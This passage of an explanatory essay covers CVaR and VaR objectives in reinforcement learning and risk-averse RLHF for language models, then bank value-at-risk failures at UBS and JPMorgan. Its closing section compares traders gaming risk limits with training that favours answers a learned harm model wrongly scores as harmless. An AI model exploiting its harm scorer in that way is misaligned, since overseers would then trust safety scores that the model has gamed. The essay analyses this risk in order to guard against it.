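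(0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10) / 0.5 = −14

If it takes the certain 0, the worst half of the outcomes are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. The best achievable CVaR is therefore 0, but the method gives 4. The table shows the scores for three of the opponent's possible weights on the first state.

| Weight on the first state | Score if the agent gambles | Score if it takes the certain 0 | Higher of the two |
|--|--|--|--|
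| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In the real problem, the agent commits to an action and the opponent then picks the most damaging weight on the first state. The opponent picks 0.4 against the gamble, for a score of −14, and 1 against the certain 0, for a score of 0. The decomposition reverses the order, so the agent chooses its action after seeing the weight. If the opponent puts all its weight on the first state to hurt the cautious agent, the agent switches to the gamble and scores 40. The opponent therefore does best with a weight of 0.6, which gives a score of 4.

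At that weight the two actions tie, so the method may pick the gamble over the certain 0, even though the gamble's true CVaR is −14.

*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* proves that the method's score is never below the true CVaR of the policy it describes, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The two values differ when the policy's action depends on the running risk level. The most damaging reweighting over the whole episode may then require a risk level at which the policy would have acted differently, so the step-by-step calculation leaves that reweighting out.

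The same paper shows that there isn't always a single policy, conditioned on the running risk level, that is optimal for every initial α. Such a policy was one of the method's main attractions. In a version of the example with a third action, agents that start at 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with a running level of 50%, but each needs a different action there. The paper recommends training a separate policy for each intended level of risk.

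Hau and colleagues found that a similar decomposition for EVaR gives wrong values even for a fixed policy. Their corrected version evaluates a fixed policy correctly but still fails when used to choose one. For VaR, a decomposition works for both evaluating and choosing a policy. VaR is the highest return that the agent can reach or exceed with a given probability, so the agent and the planner are both maximising and the order of their choices doesn't matter. This makes VaR the easiest of the three measures to plan for, although it ignores how bad a disaster is.

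### Remembering how much is left to earn

An older method, from Bäuerle and Ott (2011), avoids the error. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which a policy's CVaR is the maximum, over all targets, of the target minus 1/α times the average shortfall below it. For a fixed target, the agent only has to minimise an average, so dynamic programming works again. The agent has to remember how much of the target it still needs to earn, so the method adds this amount to the state. The planner solves the problem for every target and picks the target with the best score.

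In the counterexample, with a target of 10, the certain 0 gives an average shortfall of 5 and the gamble gives 12, so the agent takes the certain 0 and scores 10 − 5/0.5 = 0. With a target of 100, the gamble gives the smaller average shortfall, 75 against 95, so the agent gambles and scores 100 − 75/0.5 = −50. No target scores above 0, so the method correctly chooses the certain 0. Wang and colleagues use this method in their algorithm for tasks with many steps.

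It has practical drawbacks. The remaining amount can take any value, so even a small task has infinitely many states. The agent also gets no feedback until the episode ends, when it learns by how much it missed the target.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) removes the second drawback by rewarding the agent at each step for reducing its shortfall. Suppose the target is 10, the environment's rewards are 4, 3 and 1, and there is no discounting. The old method gives the agent 0, 0 and −2, and the new one gives it 4, 3 and 1. If the environment's last reward were 5, the new method would give only 3, because the agent needs only 3 more to reach the target. The new method's rewards always add up to the target minus the final shortfall, so the best policy is the same under both methods.

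The change also fixes a mathematical problem. With the old rewards, a value of zero for every state satisfies the planning equation, so an algorithm that starts from a poor guess can converge to that uninformative answer. Muni and colleagues prove that their version has only one bounded solution, the correct one.

They still have to round the remaining amount to a grid. The bound on the error in CVaR is proportional to the grid spacing divided by α, so keeping the same guarantee at α = 0.001% as at 5% requires a grid 5,000 times finer.

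The method was tested on a simulated robot that crosses a map with craters. Each step subtracts 1 from the robot's return, entering a crater subtracts 10, and the robot sometimes slips in the wrong direction. One training run covered all the risk levels α from 1% to 100%, because each level needs only a different starting target. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which applies to policies that track a risk level instead of a target. At small α, the robot took a longer route, entered fewer craters and had a higher CVaR than a robot that maximised its average return. The map was small enough for the program to store a value for every state, action and target.

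### Training on only the worst episodes

In larger tasks, the policy is usually a neural network, and engineers often train it by policy gradient. The learner runs a batch of episodes and adjusts the network so that actions from episodes with high returns become more likely. The CVaR version uses only the worst fraction α of the batch. It makes the actions in these episodes less likely, weighting each episode by how far its return falls below the edge of the tail.

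*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes several problems with learning from only the worst fraction α of episodes. At α = 10%, a batch of 20 episodes leaves two to learn from, and at α = 0.001%, a batch would need 100,000 episodes to supply one. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) called a related problem "blindness to success". The calculation leaves out good episodes, so it does not reinforce a much better way of acting when the learner happens to find one.

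The learner can also learn nothing from the worst episodes. Suppose α is 5% and a half-trained policy picks reckless in 10% of episodes. The worst 5% of episodes then all return 0, so none falls below the tail's cutoff, which is also 0. Every weight is zero and the network doesn't change, even though the policy causes a disaster in one of every ten episodes. The network also doesn't change if it picks fast and the batch contains no disasters, because every return is then 1.

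Greenberg and colleagues' remedy is to collect more episodes under dangerous conditions. Like importance sampling, this requires some control over the environment's randomness, which is possible in a simulator but not on a city street.

Luo and Delage instead use the fact that CVaR at α is the average of VaR at every level from 0 to α. VaR allows step-by-step planning, so the learner can use every episode to estimate it. They train the network on a mixture of the usual CVaR gradient and a gradient based on these VaR values. Both gradients are meant to raise CVaR, so the objective doesn't change.

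They compared the mixture with the standard CVaR gradient and other recent methods on three simulated tasks, with 20 episodes per update and ten runs of each.

| Task | Risky choice | α | Result |
|--|--|--|--|
| Maze | A shortcut through a cell whose reward has a standard deviation of 30 | 10% | The standard method learned no reasonable policy; the mixture quickly settled on the longer, safe path |
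| Lunar lander | Landing on the right, which adds a random reward with a standard deviation of 100 | 20% | Only the mixture came close to always landing on the left |
| Inverted pendulum | Balancing in an area where every step adds a random reward with a standard deviation of 10 | 20% | The standard method avoided the area but learned slowly; the mixture avoided it and learned faster |

This is good evidence that the mixture learns faster, but nobody has shown that the VaR part converges from an arbitrary starting point. The trained policy also depends only on the current state, although the policy with the highest CVaR generally has to depend on what has happened so far.

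None of the three tasks contains a rare disaster. In the maze, an agent that takes the shortcut loses more than 31 points about one time in six, so it encounters this loss almost as soon as it starts exploring.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, worked much further out in the tail, at α = 0.1%. During training they estimated CVaR by the peaks-over-threshold method, so large losses outside the worst 0.1% also affected the network. If no threshold gave an acceptable fit, the program used the ordinary estimate instead.

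Their main test is a hedging problem. A network trades a stock daily for 63 days to offset losses on an option. The stock starts at 100, and the option pays out if the stock ends above 140. The simulated price can jump, but with the settings they chose, only about 2.5% of runs contain a jump. The table shows hedging errors, with higher figures meaning larger losses.

| Hedging error | Trained on the ordinary CVaR estimate | Trained on the extreme-value estimate |
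|--|--|--|
| All conditions: mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All conditions: 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme conditions: mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme conditions: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme conditions: largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme conditions are 3,000 simulated price paths whose option payout was in the top 0.1%. The improvement on these paths came with almost no loss of performance under ordinary conditions, and it also appeared with 50,000 training paths instead of 400,000.

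In a comparison over four training runs, both methods ended with about the same CVaR at 0.1%, the quantity they were trained to improve. The extreme-value version mainly reached that level sooner and more steadily. Pérez Mendoza and Godin therefore warn that the results under extreme conditions don't imply an equal reduction in overall risk.

The method also depends on near misses, which stock prices supply but a policy like fast doesn't.

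### Tail objectives for language models

Developers often fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each answer is an episode, and its score is the return. The usual objective is the average score, so many good answers can make up for a few terrible ones.

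In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) replaced the average with CVaR. To avoid blindness to success, they started from a model already fine-tuned on acceptable text and used every answer in the early batches. They then gradually reduced the share of answers they trained on to the worst fraction α, which was between 20% and 40% in the settings they compared.

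They used two small models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. One task was to finish a film review in a positive tone, and the others were to continue online text without being toxic. The table gives average scores for completions of the most negative or toxic prompts. Higher scores are better.

| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|--|--|--|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
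| Toxic comments (Jigsaw), GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxic web text (RealToxicityPrompts), GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The toxicity results varied little between training runs. The improvement in the GPT-2 review scores is less certain, because those scores had standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three runs. The GPT-J figures come from a single run. The risk-averse GPT-2 model was slightly worse at predicting ordinary review text.

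These figures are averages over difficult prompts, so they show that the model usually handles a hostile prompt better, but not how bad its worst answer is. A model could score well on this measure and still write something appalling once in ten thousand attempts.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of harm. It starts from Safe RLHF, an existing method in which a second model scores each answer for harmfulness and training limits the average score. It replaces that limit with a requirement based on first-order stochastic dominance. Suppose we rank each model's answers from least to most harmful. A new model dominates a reference model in the safe direction if its harm score is no higher than the reference model's at every rank. It would then be at least as good on average, on CVaR at every α, and on any other weighted average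 of the ranked scores that gives more weight to worse answers.

The training objective is weaker than full dominance. It adds up the improvements at the ranks where the new model is better, without subtracting the losses at the ranks where it is worse, and requires the total to reach a set level, which was 10 in the experiments. Suppose the new model's costs are 20 lower over the best 95% of ranks and 100 higher over the worst 5%. The total improvement is 19, so the model passes, although its worst answers are far more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues state that the guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no rank gets worse. They report that such worsening usually shrinks towards zero by the end of training.

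A designer can also give more weight to the highest-cost ranks. In tests of seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, the version weighted like CVaR gave safe answers to 97% of test prompts, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% for the model before either kind of safety training. Equal weight on all ranks gave 92%, so the gain came from the emphasis on the tail and not from dominance alone. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had a higher average cost and less helpful answers, but its worst answers had a lower cost.

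The cost model that had guided the training also scored those answers. For a more independent check, the researchers used HarmBench, a set of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The CVaR version was less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with a tie on the rest. Each figure varied by 7 or 8 percentage points between training runs, so neither method had a clear advantage. Both did far better than the model without safety training.

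Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model that takes α as an input. A medical service may want a much more cautious model than a creative-writing tool, and training a separate model for each is expensive. They train the model on many values of α drawn from a chosen range. A small extra network turns α into a mixture of several sets of adjustments to the model's parameters, and another predicts where the tail begins for each prompt.

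Liu and colleagues tested models from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They report that the single model performed about as well as models trained for individual risk levels, and that adjusting parameters controlled risk more reliably than stating the desired level in the prompt. The impossibility result for universal policies doesn't seem to rule out such a model, since the user sets α once and it stays fixed for the whole answer.

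Their objective takes CVaR over the possible answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts. This protects against an occasional terrible answer to an ordinary prompt, but not against a rare prompt that always produces a terrible answer. Suppose one prompt in a thousand always leads to a return of 0 and every other prompt always returns 1. The objective is then 0.999 at every α, the same as the average return. This gap is serious because much of the danger in a language model comes from unusual prompts.

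### Common faults and rare catastrophes

The harms in these language-model experiments were mostly common and fairly mild. Negative reviews and rude comments are everyday text, and an α of 20% to 40% covers a large share of all answers. The best of Chittepu and colleagues' models gave safe answers 97% of the time, which still leaves about 3,000 unsafe answers in 100,000. Some of those may be serious, but a failure that common is easy to find and train against.

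A catastrophe with a probability of one in 10 million would probably never occur in training. The CVaR gradient would then contain no information about it, however small the designer made α. Training against common faults might still reduce rare ones that have the same cause, such as a general willingness to help with harmful requests. The HarmBench results give this some support, because training on one set of prompts also made the model less harmful on another. But they don't show that a tail objective reduces rare faults better than a limit on average cost does.

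Researchers could test this directly by training a model to produce a harmless stand-in for a severe failure, such as revealing a fake password, on about one prompt in 10,000. They would then fine-tune some copies with an average objective and others with a tail objective, using data that didn't include the failure, and sample each copy a few million times. If the tail objective made the failure much rarer, that would be the first good evidence that it protects against failures absent from the fine-tuning data.

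## What banks learned from value-at-risk

A learner may meet its tail objective by taking risks that the objective doesn't measure. Most of the evidence on this comes from banks, where traders have spent decades trying to earn as much as possible within limits based on a risk measure.

### From a bank limit to a capital rule

In the early 1990s, JPMorgan's senior managers received a short report every afternoon that summarized the bank's market risk in a single figure, value-at-risk (VaR). VaR is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. JPMorgan published its method in 1994, and other banks adopted it. VaR measured the risk of bonds, shares and currencies on one scale, so a bank could give each trading desk a limit and check it daily without studying every position.

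In 1996 the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, added VaR to its capital rules. A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other creditors lose anything. Banks with approved models could calculate the capital they needed for trading from their own 99% ten-day VaR, the loss they expected to exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. The rule multiplied this figure by at least three, and by up to four for a bank whose losses exceeded its daily VaR too often.

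From then on, a position with a low VaR used little of a desk's limit and little of the bank's capital, so traders and managers both had a reason to look for such positions.

### UBS and the calm years

UBS, a Swiss bank, wrote down about $42.8 billion on securities tied mainly to American mortgages in 2007 and the first half of 2008. According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the largest source of loss was a holding of "super senior" securities with a face value of about $50 billion. These were the safest slices of bundles of mortgage debt, with the top credit rating, AAA, and they paid so little interest that the trade was worthwhile only on a huge scale.

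UBS's risk figures showed almost no risk from the holding, for two reasons. The models relied on the AAA rating, although a fall in the housing market could suddenly wipe out the slices below the super senior ones. UBS had also bought protection against the first 2% to 4% of losses on some positions and treated those positions as fully hedged. Because staff regarded the holding as "VaR neutral", it dropped out of key internal reports, and most business lines had no limit on its face value. Protection of 4% on $50 billion would have covered $2 billion, but UBS wrote down about $21.7 billion.

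A low VaR also meant a low capital requirement. At the end of 2007, UBS had CHF 42.1 billion of risk-weighted assets for market risk, according to its annual report for 2008. (Regulators weight a bank's positions by their estimated risk.) The bank had to hold capital of at least 8% of that, or about CHF 3.4 billion, for all its market risk. The super senior write-downs alone were more than six times that requirement.

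UBS based both its VaR and its stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news account of the bank's report to shareholders. Stress tests are supposed to compensate for data from good years by estimating losses in an unusually bad market. But UBS had discarded harsher settings as unrealistic, and the real shocks were far larger than any in its tests.

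The errors showed up in the number of exceptions, which are days when a bank loses more than its VaR. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reported that UBS had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007. Credit Suisse had seven. A quarter has about 64 trading days, so a correct 99% VaR would produce fewer than one exception on average. If each day independently had a 1% chance of an exception, the probability of 16 or more in a quarter would be about 3 in a billion billion.

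Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, and UBS's model may simply have understated how much losses varied. If losses followed a bell curve with a standard deviation about three and a half times the one in the model, UBS should have expected 16 exceptions in 64 days.

The same reasoning applies to a remark from August 2007, when David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Under a bell curve, a daily loss that large should occur about once in 10^135 years. If Goldman's estimate of the standard deviation was five times too low, the moves were only five standard deviations, but even one daily loss of that size should occur about once in 14,000 years, so the assumed shape of the tail must have been wrong as well.

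The 16 exceptions were UBS's first since 1998. A correct 99% VaR would have produced about 21 over the roughly eight and a half years before them. Anyone who judged the model by its record would have thought it too cautious until the quarter when it proved far too optimistic.

### A new model at JPMorgan

JPMorgan's loss in 2012 had a different cause. The bank received a warning from its VaR model and changed the model. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014) describes a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. The traders bought insurance on risky companies and paid for part of it by selling insurance on safer ones. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months.

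In January 2012, the unit that held the portfolio exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row. It also exceeded the higher limit for the whole bank. On 30 January, the unit switched to a new VaR model, which immediately appeared to halve its risk. JPMorgan later discovered errors in the new model's formulas and operation and went back to the old one. By December, the portfolio had lost $6.2 billion.

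If a new model halves a bank's measured risk and the limit stays the same, traders can double their positions. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised JPMorgan for not lowering its limit after it switched models. The subcommittee's report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), describes risk models "manipulated to downplay risk" and limits that staff routinely ignored. It recommends that regulators investigate any model that substantially lowers a bank's reported risk.

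The traders also influenced the figures in the accounts. Banks usually value such contracts halfway between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell. As losses mounted, JPMorgan's traders used whichever price was more favourable, and the bank later had to reduce its reported revenue for the quarter by $660 million.

The unit's managers also disregarded several other risk figures. They respected only one limit, a simple cap on how much the portfolio's value would change if the extra interest that markets demand for credit risk rose by a tenth on every position. When the head of the unit learned in March that the portfolio had exceeded this limit, she stopped the trading immediately.

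### Losses beyond the quantile

A VaR rule can also lead a bank to take on more risk of extreme losses, even when the bank follows the rule honestly and its model is correct. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) lists this among the faults of the 1996 rule, which "incentivised banks to take on tail risk".

Suppose a bank sells insurance against a market crash. It receives $1 million and has a 0.5% chance of losing $300 million over the next ten days. On average it loses about $500,000, so the trade is bad even for someone who cares only about averages. But because the chance of a loss is below 1%, VaR at the 99% level shows a gain of $1 million. If the bank sold a hundred of these contracts on the same crash, it could lose $30 billion, while its VaR would show a gain of $100 million.

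Because VaR is not subadditive, it can also rise when a bank spreads its risk. With three contracts on unrelated events, the chance of a payout exceeds 1% and VaR jumps to a loss of $298 million, so a trader with a VaR limit has an incentive to put everything on a single rare event.

A VaR limit can make large losses larger than they would be without it, even for ordinary, risk-averse investors. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, recall an earlier result that when the limit forces such an investor to avoid moderate losses, the investor accepts larger losses in exchange in the very worst markets, where protection costs the most.

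A bank can build up risk that value-at-risk misses without anyone having bad intentions. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that UBS's managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for the sake of bonuses. The people who built up the super senior holding thought it was safe, and they were still adding to it in the second quarter of 2007. But UBS rewarded short-term profit, and it set its investment bank ambitious targets while staying conservative about measured risk. Staff who look for profit under those conditions will tend to find trades whose risk the measure misses, even if nobody understands why the trades look so good.

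### The change to expected shortfall

In 2013, the Basel Committee proposed replacing 99% VaR with 97.5% expected shortfall, which is CVaR with α = 2.5%. For losses that follow a bell curve, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change alone would hardly affect a bank with ordinary positions. Even for a fairly heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), expected shortfall is only 11% higher. But the contract on a market crash goes from a $1 million gain under VaR to a $59 million loss under expected shortfall, because the average over the worst 2.5% of periods includes the crash.

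Expected shortfall alone would not have helped UBS much, because a model fitted to calm years underestimates both the value-at-risk threshold and the average loss beyond it. The Committee therefore also required banks to calibrate their models to a period of severe market stress.

The 2013 proposal dealt separately with how long a bank may be stuck with a position. The old rule assumed that a bank could sell or hedge anything within ten days. UBS had allowed more time for its reserve of supposedly liquid securities, which it expected to sell within a month at an acceptable price, but it still had to write the reserve down by nearly $2 billion. The proposal gives each type of risk a liquidity horizon, meaning the time a bank would need to get out of the position in a stressed market without moving prices. The horizons range from ten days to a year. If daily losses are independent, typical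 losses grow with the square root of time, so a position with a one-year horizon (about 250 trading days) would need five times the capital of one with a ten-day horizon.

Other changes reduced the banks' freedom to choose their own figures. The Committee barred internal models for securitised products, such as UBS's super senior holding, because it doubted that the models could capture the risks. Supervisors would also approve models desk by desk, and a bank would have to use a standard formula for any desk whose forecasts didn't match its results. As BIS's *Revised market risk framework* (2017) explains, a bank using its own models adds together expected shortfall, a charge for defaults, and an extra charge for risks that it can't model properly.

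The Basel Committee (2016) estimated that the final standard would raise capital requirements for market risk by 22% at the median bank and by a weighted average of 40%. The standard was due to take effect on 1 January 2019, but the Committee later moved the date to 2023. In mid-2025 the European Commission postponed the EU's version to January 2027, and the Bank of England proposed delaying the rules on internal models to 2028. US regulators had published a proposal in 2023 but still had no final rule by mid-2025.

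### Zero measured risk at any size

Unlike VaR, expected shortfall takes account of how deep losses go, but Armstrong and Brigo prove that it can still fail completely against a trader who doesn't care about the depth of a loss. They give two reasons to expect such traders. A trader who ruins a bank loses only a job and a reputation, however large the loss. And the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people who are losing often prefer to gamble.

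A position that gains $1 million with a probability of 99.9% and loses $24 million otherwise has an expected shortfall of zero over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. Those outcomes consist of a 0.1% chance of losing $24 million and a 2.4% chance of gaining $1 million, which cancel when weighted by probability. Suppose the position costs nothing to enter, and the trader takes many copies of it.

| Copies | Usual gain | Loss in one period in 1,000 | 97.5% expected shortfall | Average squared loss (in $ millions, squared) |
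|--|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | $1 million | $24 million | 0 | 0.6 |
| 10 | $10 million | $240 million | 0 | 58 |
| 1,000 | $1 billion | $24 billion | 0 | 576,000 |

The argument works for every coherent risk measure ρ. Let Y be the trader's existing portfolio, X a position with zero or negative measured risk, and λ the number of copies. Subadditivity gives the first step below, and positive homogeneity the second:

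ρ(Y + λX) ≤ ρ(Y) + ρ(λX) = ρ(Y) + λρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y)

The portfolio's measured risk never rises, however many copies of X the trader adds. If X also costs nothing and has some chance of a gain, the trader's expected winnings grow without bound. A stricter risk limit doesn't help, because X doesn't use up any of it. Armstrong and Brigo call X a ρ-arbitrage, and they prove that a limit based on a coherent risk measure fails to constrain such a trader exactly when the market contains a ρ-arbitrage.

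The practical question is whether real markets do. In the example, the position can cost nothing only if the market prices the bad event as though its probability were 4%, since 0.96 × 1 = 0.04 × 24. That is 40 times, or 1/α times, the true probability of 0.1%. In any complete market (one where a trader can buy or sell every possible payoff), a limit on expected shortfall also fails if insurance against some event costs at least 1/α times the average payout, ignoring interest.

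In the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices, this condition always holds. As the crash gets rarer, the price of insurance relative to the average payout rises without limit, so expected shortfall fails at every α. But the positions involved can be unrealistic. Suppose a stock has an average return 15 percentage points above the interest rate and a volatility of 25%. Over one year, the most likely event whose insurance costs 40 times the average payout has a probability of about 1 in 7 billion. A trader selling that insurance would risk losing about $170 million for every dollar of ordinary gain, and no buyer would trust the trader to pay that much.

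At the other extreme, suppose a trader can hold no options, only assets whose returns follow a bell curve. A ρ-arbitrage at α = 1% would then require a Sharpe ratio of at least 2.67. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation. The stock above has a ratio of 0.6, and Armstrong and Brigo consider 2.67 unrealistic over a year or less.

Real markets lie somewhere between, so they tested actual prices of S&P 500 options, which are options on an index of large American companies, over five days in February 2014. They accounted for the difference between buying and selling prices and tried two models of where the index might end up. In every case they found a ρ-arbitrage at an α of 0.4% or lower, and often below 0.01%. A position that passes at a small α also passes at any larger one, so Basel's 2.5% limit would have failed on all five days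 under both models. The exact thresholds are imprecise, since two runs of the same model on one day gave 0.19% and less than 0.01%.

The proof also assumes that a trader can buy any quantity at the quoted price, which JPMorgan's traders couldn't do. Once other investors knew what the bank held, they traded against it, which made its losses worse as it tried to get out. Markets limit the size of a position in this way, but JPMorgan's portfolio had already reached $157 billion before this happened.

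### Limits that respond to size

One remedy is to penalise losses more than proportionally. In the last column of the table, the average squared loss rises a hundredfold when the position grows tenfold. A risk manager who capped it at 100 would stop the trader at 13 copies. Armstrong and Brigo prove that a limit of this kind works in any market with a finite number of assets and no riskless profits, provided that the penalty grows faster than the loss. (Their proof uses a concave utility function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed.)

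This applies the pricing view of catastrophe as a limit on the trader instead of as the trader's own objective. The risk manager has to choose how quickly the penalty grows, just as a designer has to choose L. A bank ten times as large could not take ten times the risk. Armstrong and Brigo think regulators should want this, though some would call it unfair to large banks.

The other remedy is to apply the limit repeatedly. The results so far concern a limit on the final value of a portfolio, which a trader has to satisfy only once, but banks check risk at least daily. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Constraints for Limited Liability Operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) studies a trader who can buy or sell one risky asset and must satisfy the limit at every moment. The risk manager calculates VaR or expected shortfall as if the current position will stay fixed for a set period, such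 as ten days.

Such a limit restrains the trader if and only if the asset's Sharpe ratio is below a threshold. The threshold depends on α, the length of the period and the interest rate, but not on how much loss the limit allows. For 97.5% expected shortfall over ten trading days, with no interest, the threshold is about 11.7, far above the Sharpe ratios of ordinary assets. Below the threshold, the limit works exactly like a cap on position size. For the stock above, an expected-shortfall limit of $10 million would cap the position at about $90 million.

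The cap works because a trader without options has to imitate them by trading the stock. To copy a payoff that suddenly drops from a small gain to an enormous loss, the trader needs larger and larger positions as the deadline approaches, and the cap forbids them.

A loose risk limit still does harm. In a simulation, a low limit benefited both the trader and a risk-averse manager because it led the trader to invest cautiously in a profitable asset. Once the limit exceeded about 130% of the starting capital, the manager would have been better off with no trading.

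The protection disappears again if the trader can buy and sell options directly. Armstrong and colleagues argue that such a trader can keep replacing one risky option with another, so that the portfolio always satisfies an expected-shortfall limit but still carries an enormous hidden loss.

### The case for VaR

VaR's defenders can reply that banks misused it. JPMorgan's old model worked, showing excessive risk in January, two months before the trading stopped. At UBS, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission blamed a series of mistakes, including reports that left out hedged positions and too much trust in credit ratings. Any other measure would have failed on the same inputs, and UBS's stress tests did fail.

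This reply is convincing about the two banks, but it doesn't address the insurance example, where the model is right and the bank follows the rule. A defender can respond to that example by pointing to repeated checks. Armstrong and colleagues cite work showing that a VaR limit can reduce an ordinary investor's risk when the bank recalculates it throughout the trading period.

VaR is also easier to test. A supervisor can test a daily VaR by counting exceptions, the days when the loss exceeded it. Expected shortfall forecasts the average of a few extreme losses, and a year of trading contains very few of those. Armstrong and Brigo describe a continuing debate in which some researchers argue that tests of expected shortfall are much less reliable, while others have shown that one can test it properly together with VaR. Basel's new rules base capital requirements on expected shortfall but still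 check banks' models by counting VaR exceptions.

Counting exceptions catches large errors quickly. At the rate UBS experienced in late 2007, a bank would have about five exceptions in a month instead of one every five months. Counting is much less reliable for detecting moderate errors. Basel's test covers 250 days and allows up to four exceptions without a penalty, so a model whose true exception rate is 2%, twice what it should be, still has a 44% chance of passing.

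The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses. The seller of crash insurance loses money in only 0.5% of periods, half the rate that a 99% VaR allows, and would pass the test until the crash.

### What carries over to learning systems

The lesson of the calm years carries over directly: a learner's long clean record may only show that its test conditions were mild.

JPMorgan's change of model has a close parallel in AI too. The company that trains a system usually also chooses the tests and scoring models that measure harm, often while under pressure to release. Separating the two jobs would be sensible, as would running the old test beside the new one whenever a change of test makes the system look much safer. Even if nobody tampers with the measure, training that rewards low scores from a learned model of harm can favour answers that the model wrongly scores as harmless, much as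 UBS's staff came to favour securities that its VaR wrongly scored as safe.

Losses beyond the quantile can go unmeasured in the same way. Suppose the fast policy can run at many speeds, and a higher speed raises both the return of a good episode and the disaster probability p. A learner that maximises VaR at α = 5% will go faster until p reaches 5%, or about 5,000 disasters in 100,000 episodes.

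The scaling argument mostly doesn't apply to tasks where returns have a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1, requiring a CVaR of 0.99 at α = 5% limits p to 0.05%, whatever else the learner optimizes. Without the ceiling, a policy with p = 4% could meet the same requirement by returning 4.95 in every other episode. An agent that trades, or manages a budget it can increase, may have no ceiling on its returns.

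A floor on returns gives the learner something like the trader's limited liability. If the worst possible return is 0, a crash that injures one person and a crash that kills ten both count as 0, so a learner that can no longer avoid injuring someone has no reason to avoid the deadlier crash.

Developers can also scale a policy by running more copies of it, which leaves the CVaR of a single episode unchanged. If every copy has the same flaw, the disasters may happen at the same time, as the mortgage losses did.

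Counting breaches works for learning systems only when the breaches are survivable. A bank can have 16 breaches in a quarter and then correct its model. A developer can likewise correct a system after rude answers or minor collisions, but not after a catastrophe that ends the run.

A cap on size is the crudest safeguard, but it seems to transfer best. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thought a ceiling on the face value of UBS's holdings would have made up for the weakness of the bank's risk measure, and the repeated limits that Armstrong and colleagues found effective amount to a cap on position size. For a learning system, the equivalent would be a hard limit on speed, spending or the number of copies running at once, which can be enforced without estimating p. But it limits only the quantities the designer thought to cap, and even one disaster within the cap may be too many.
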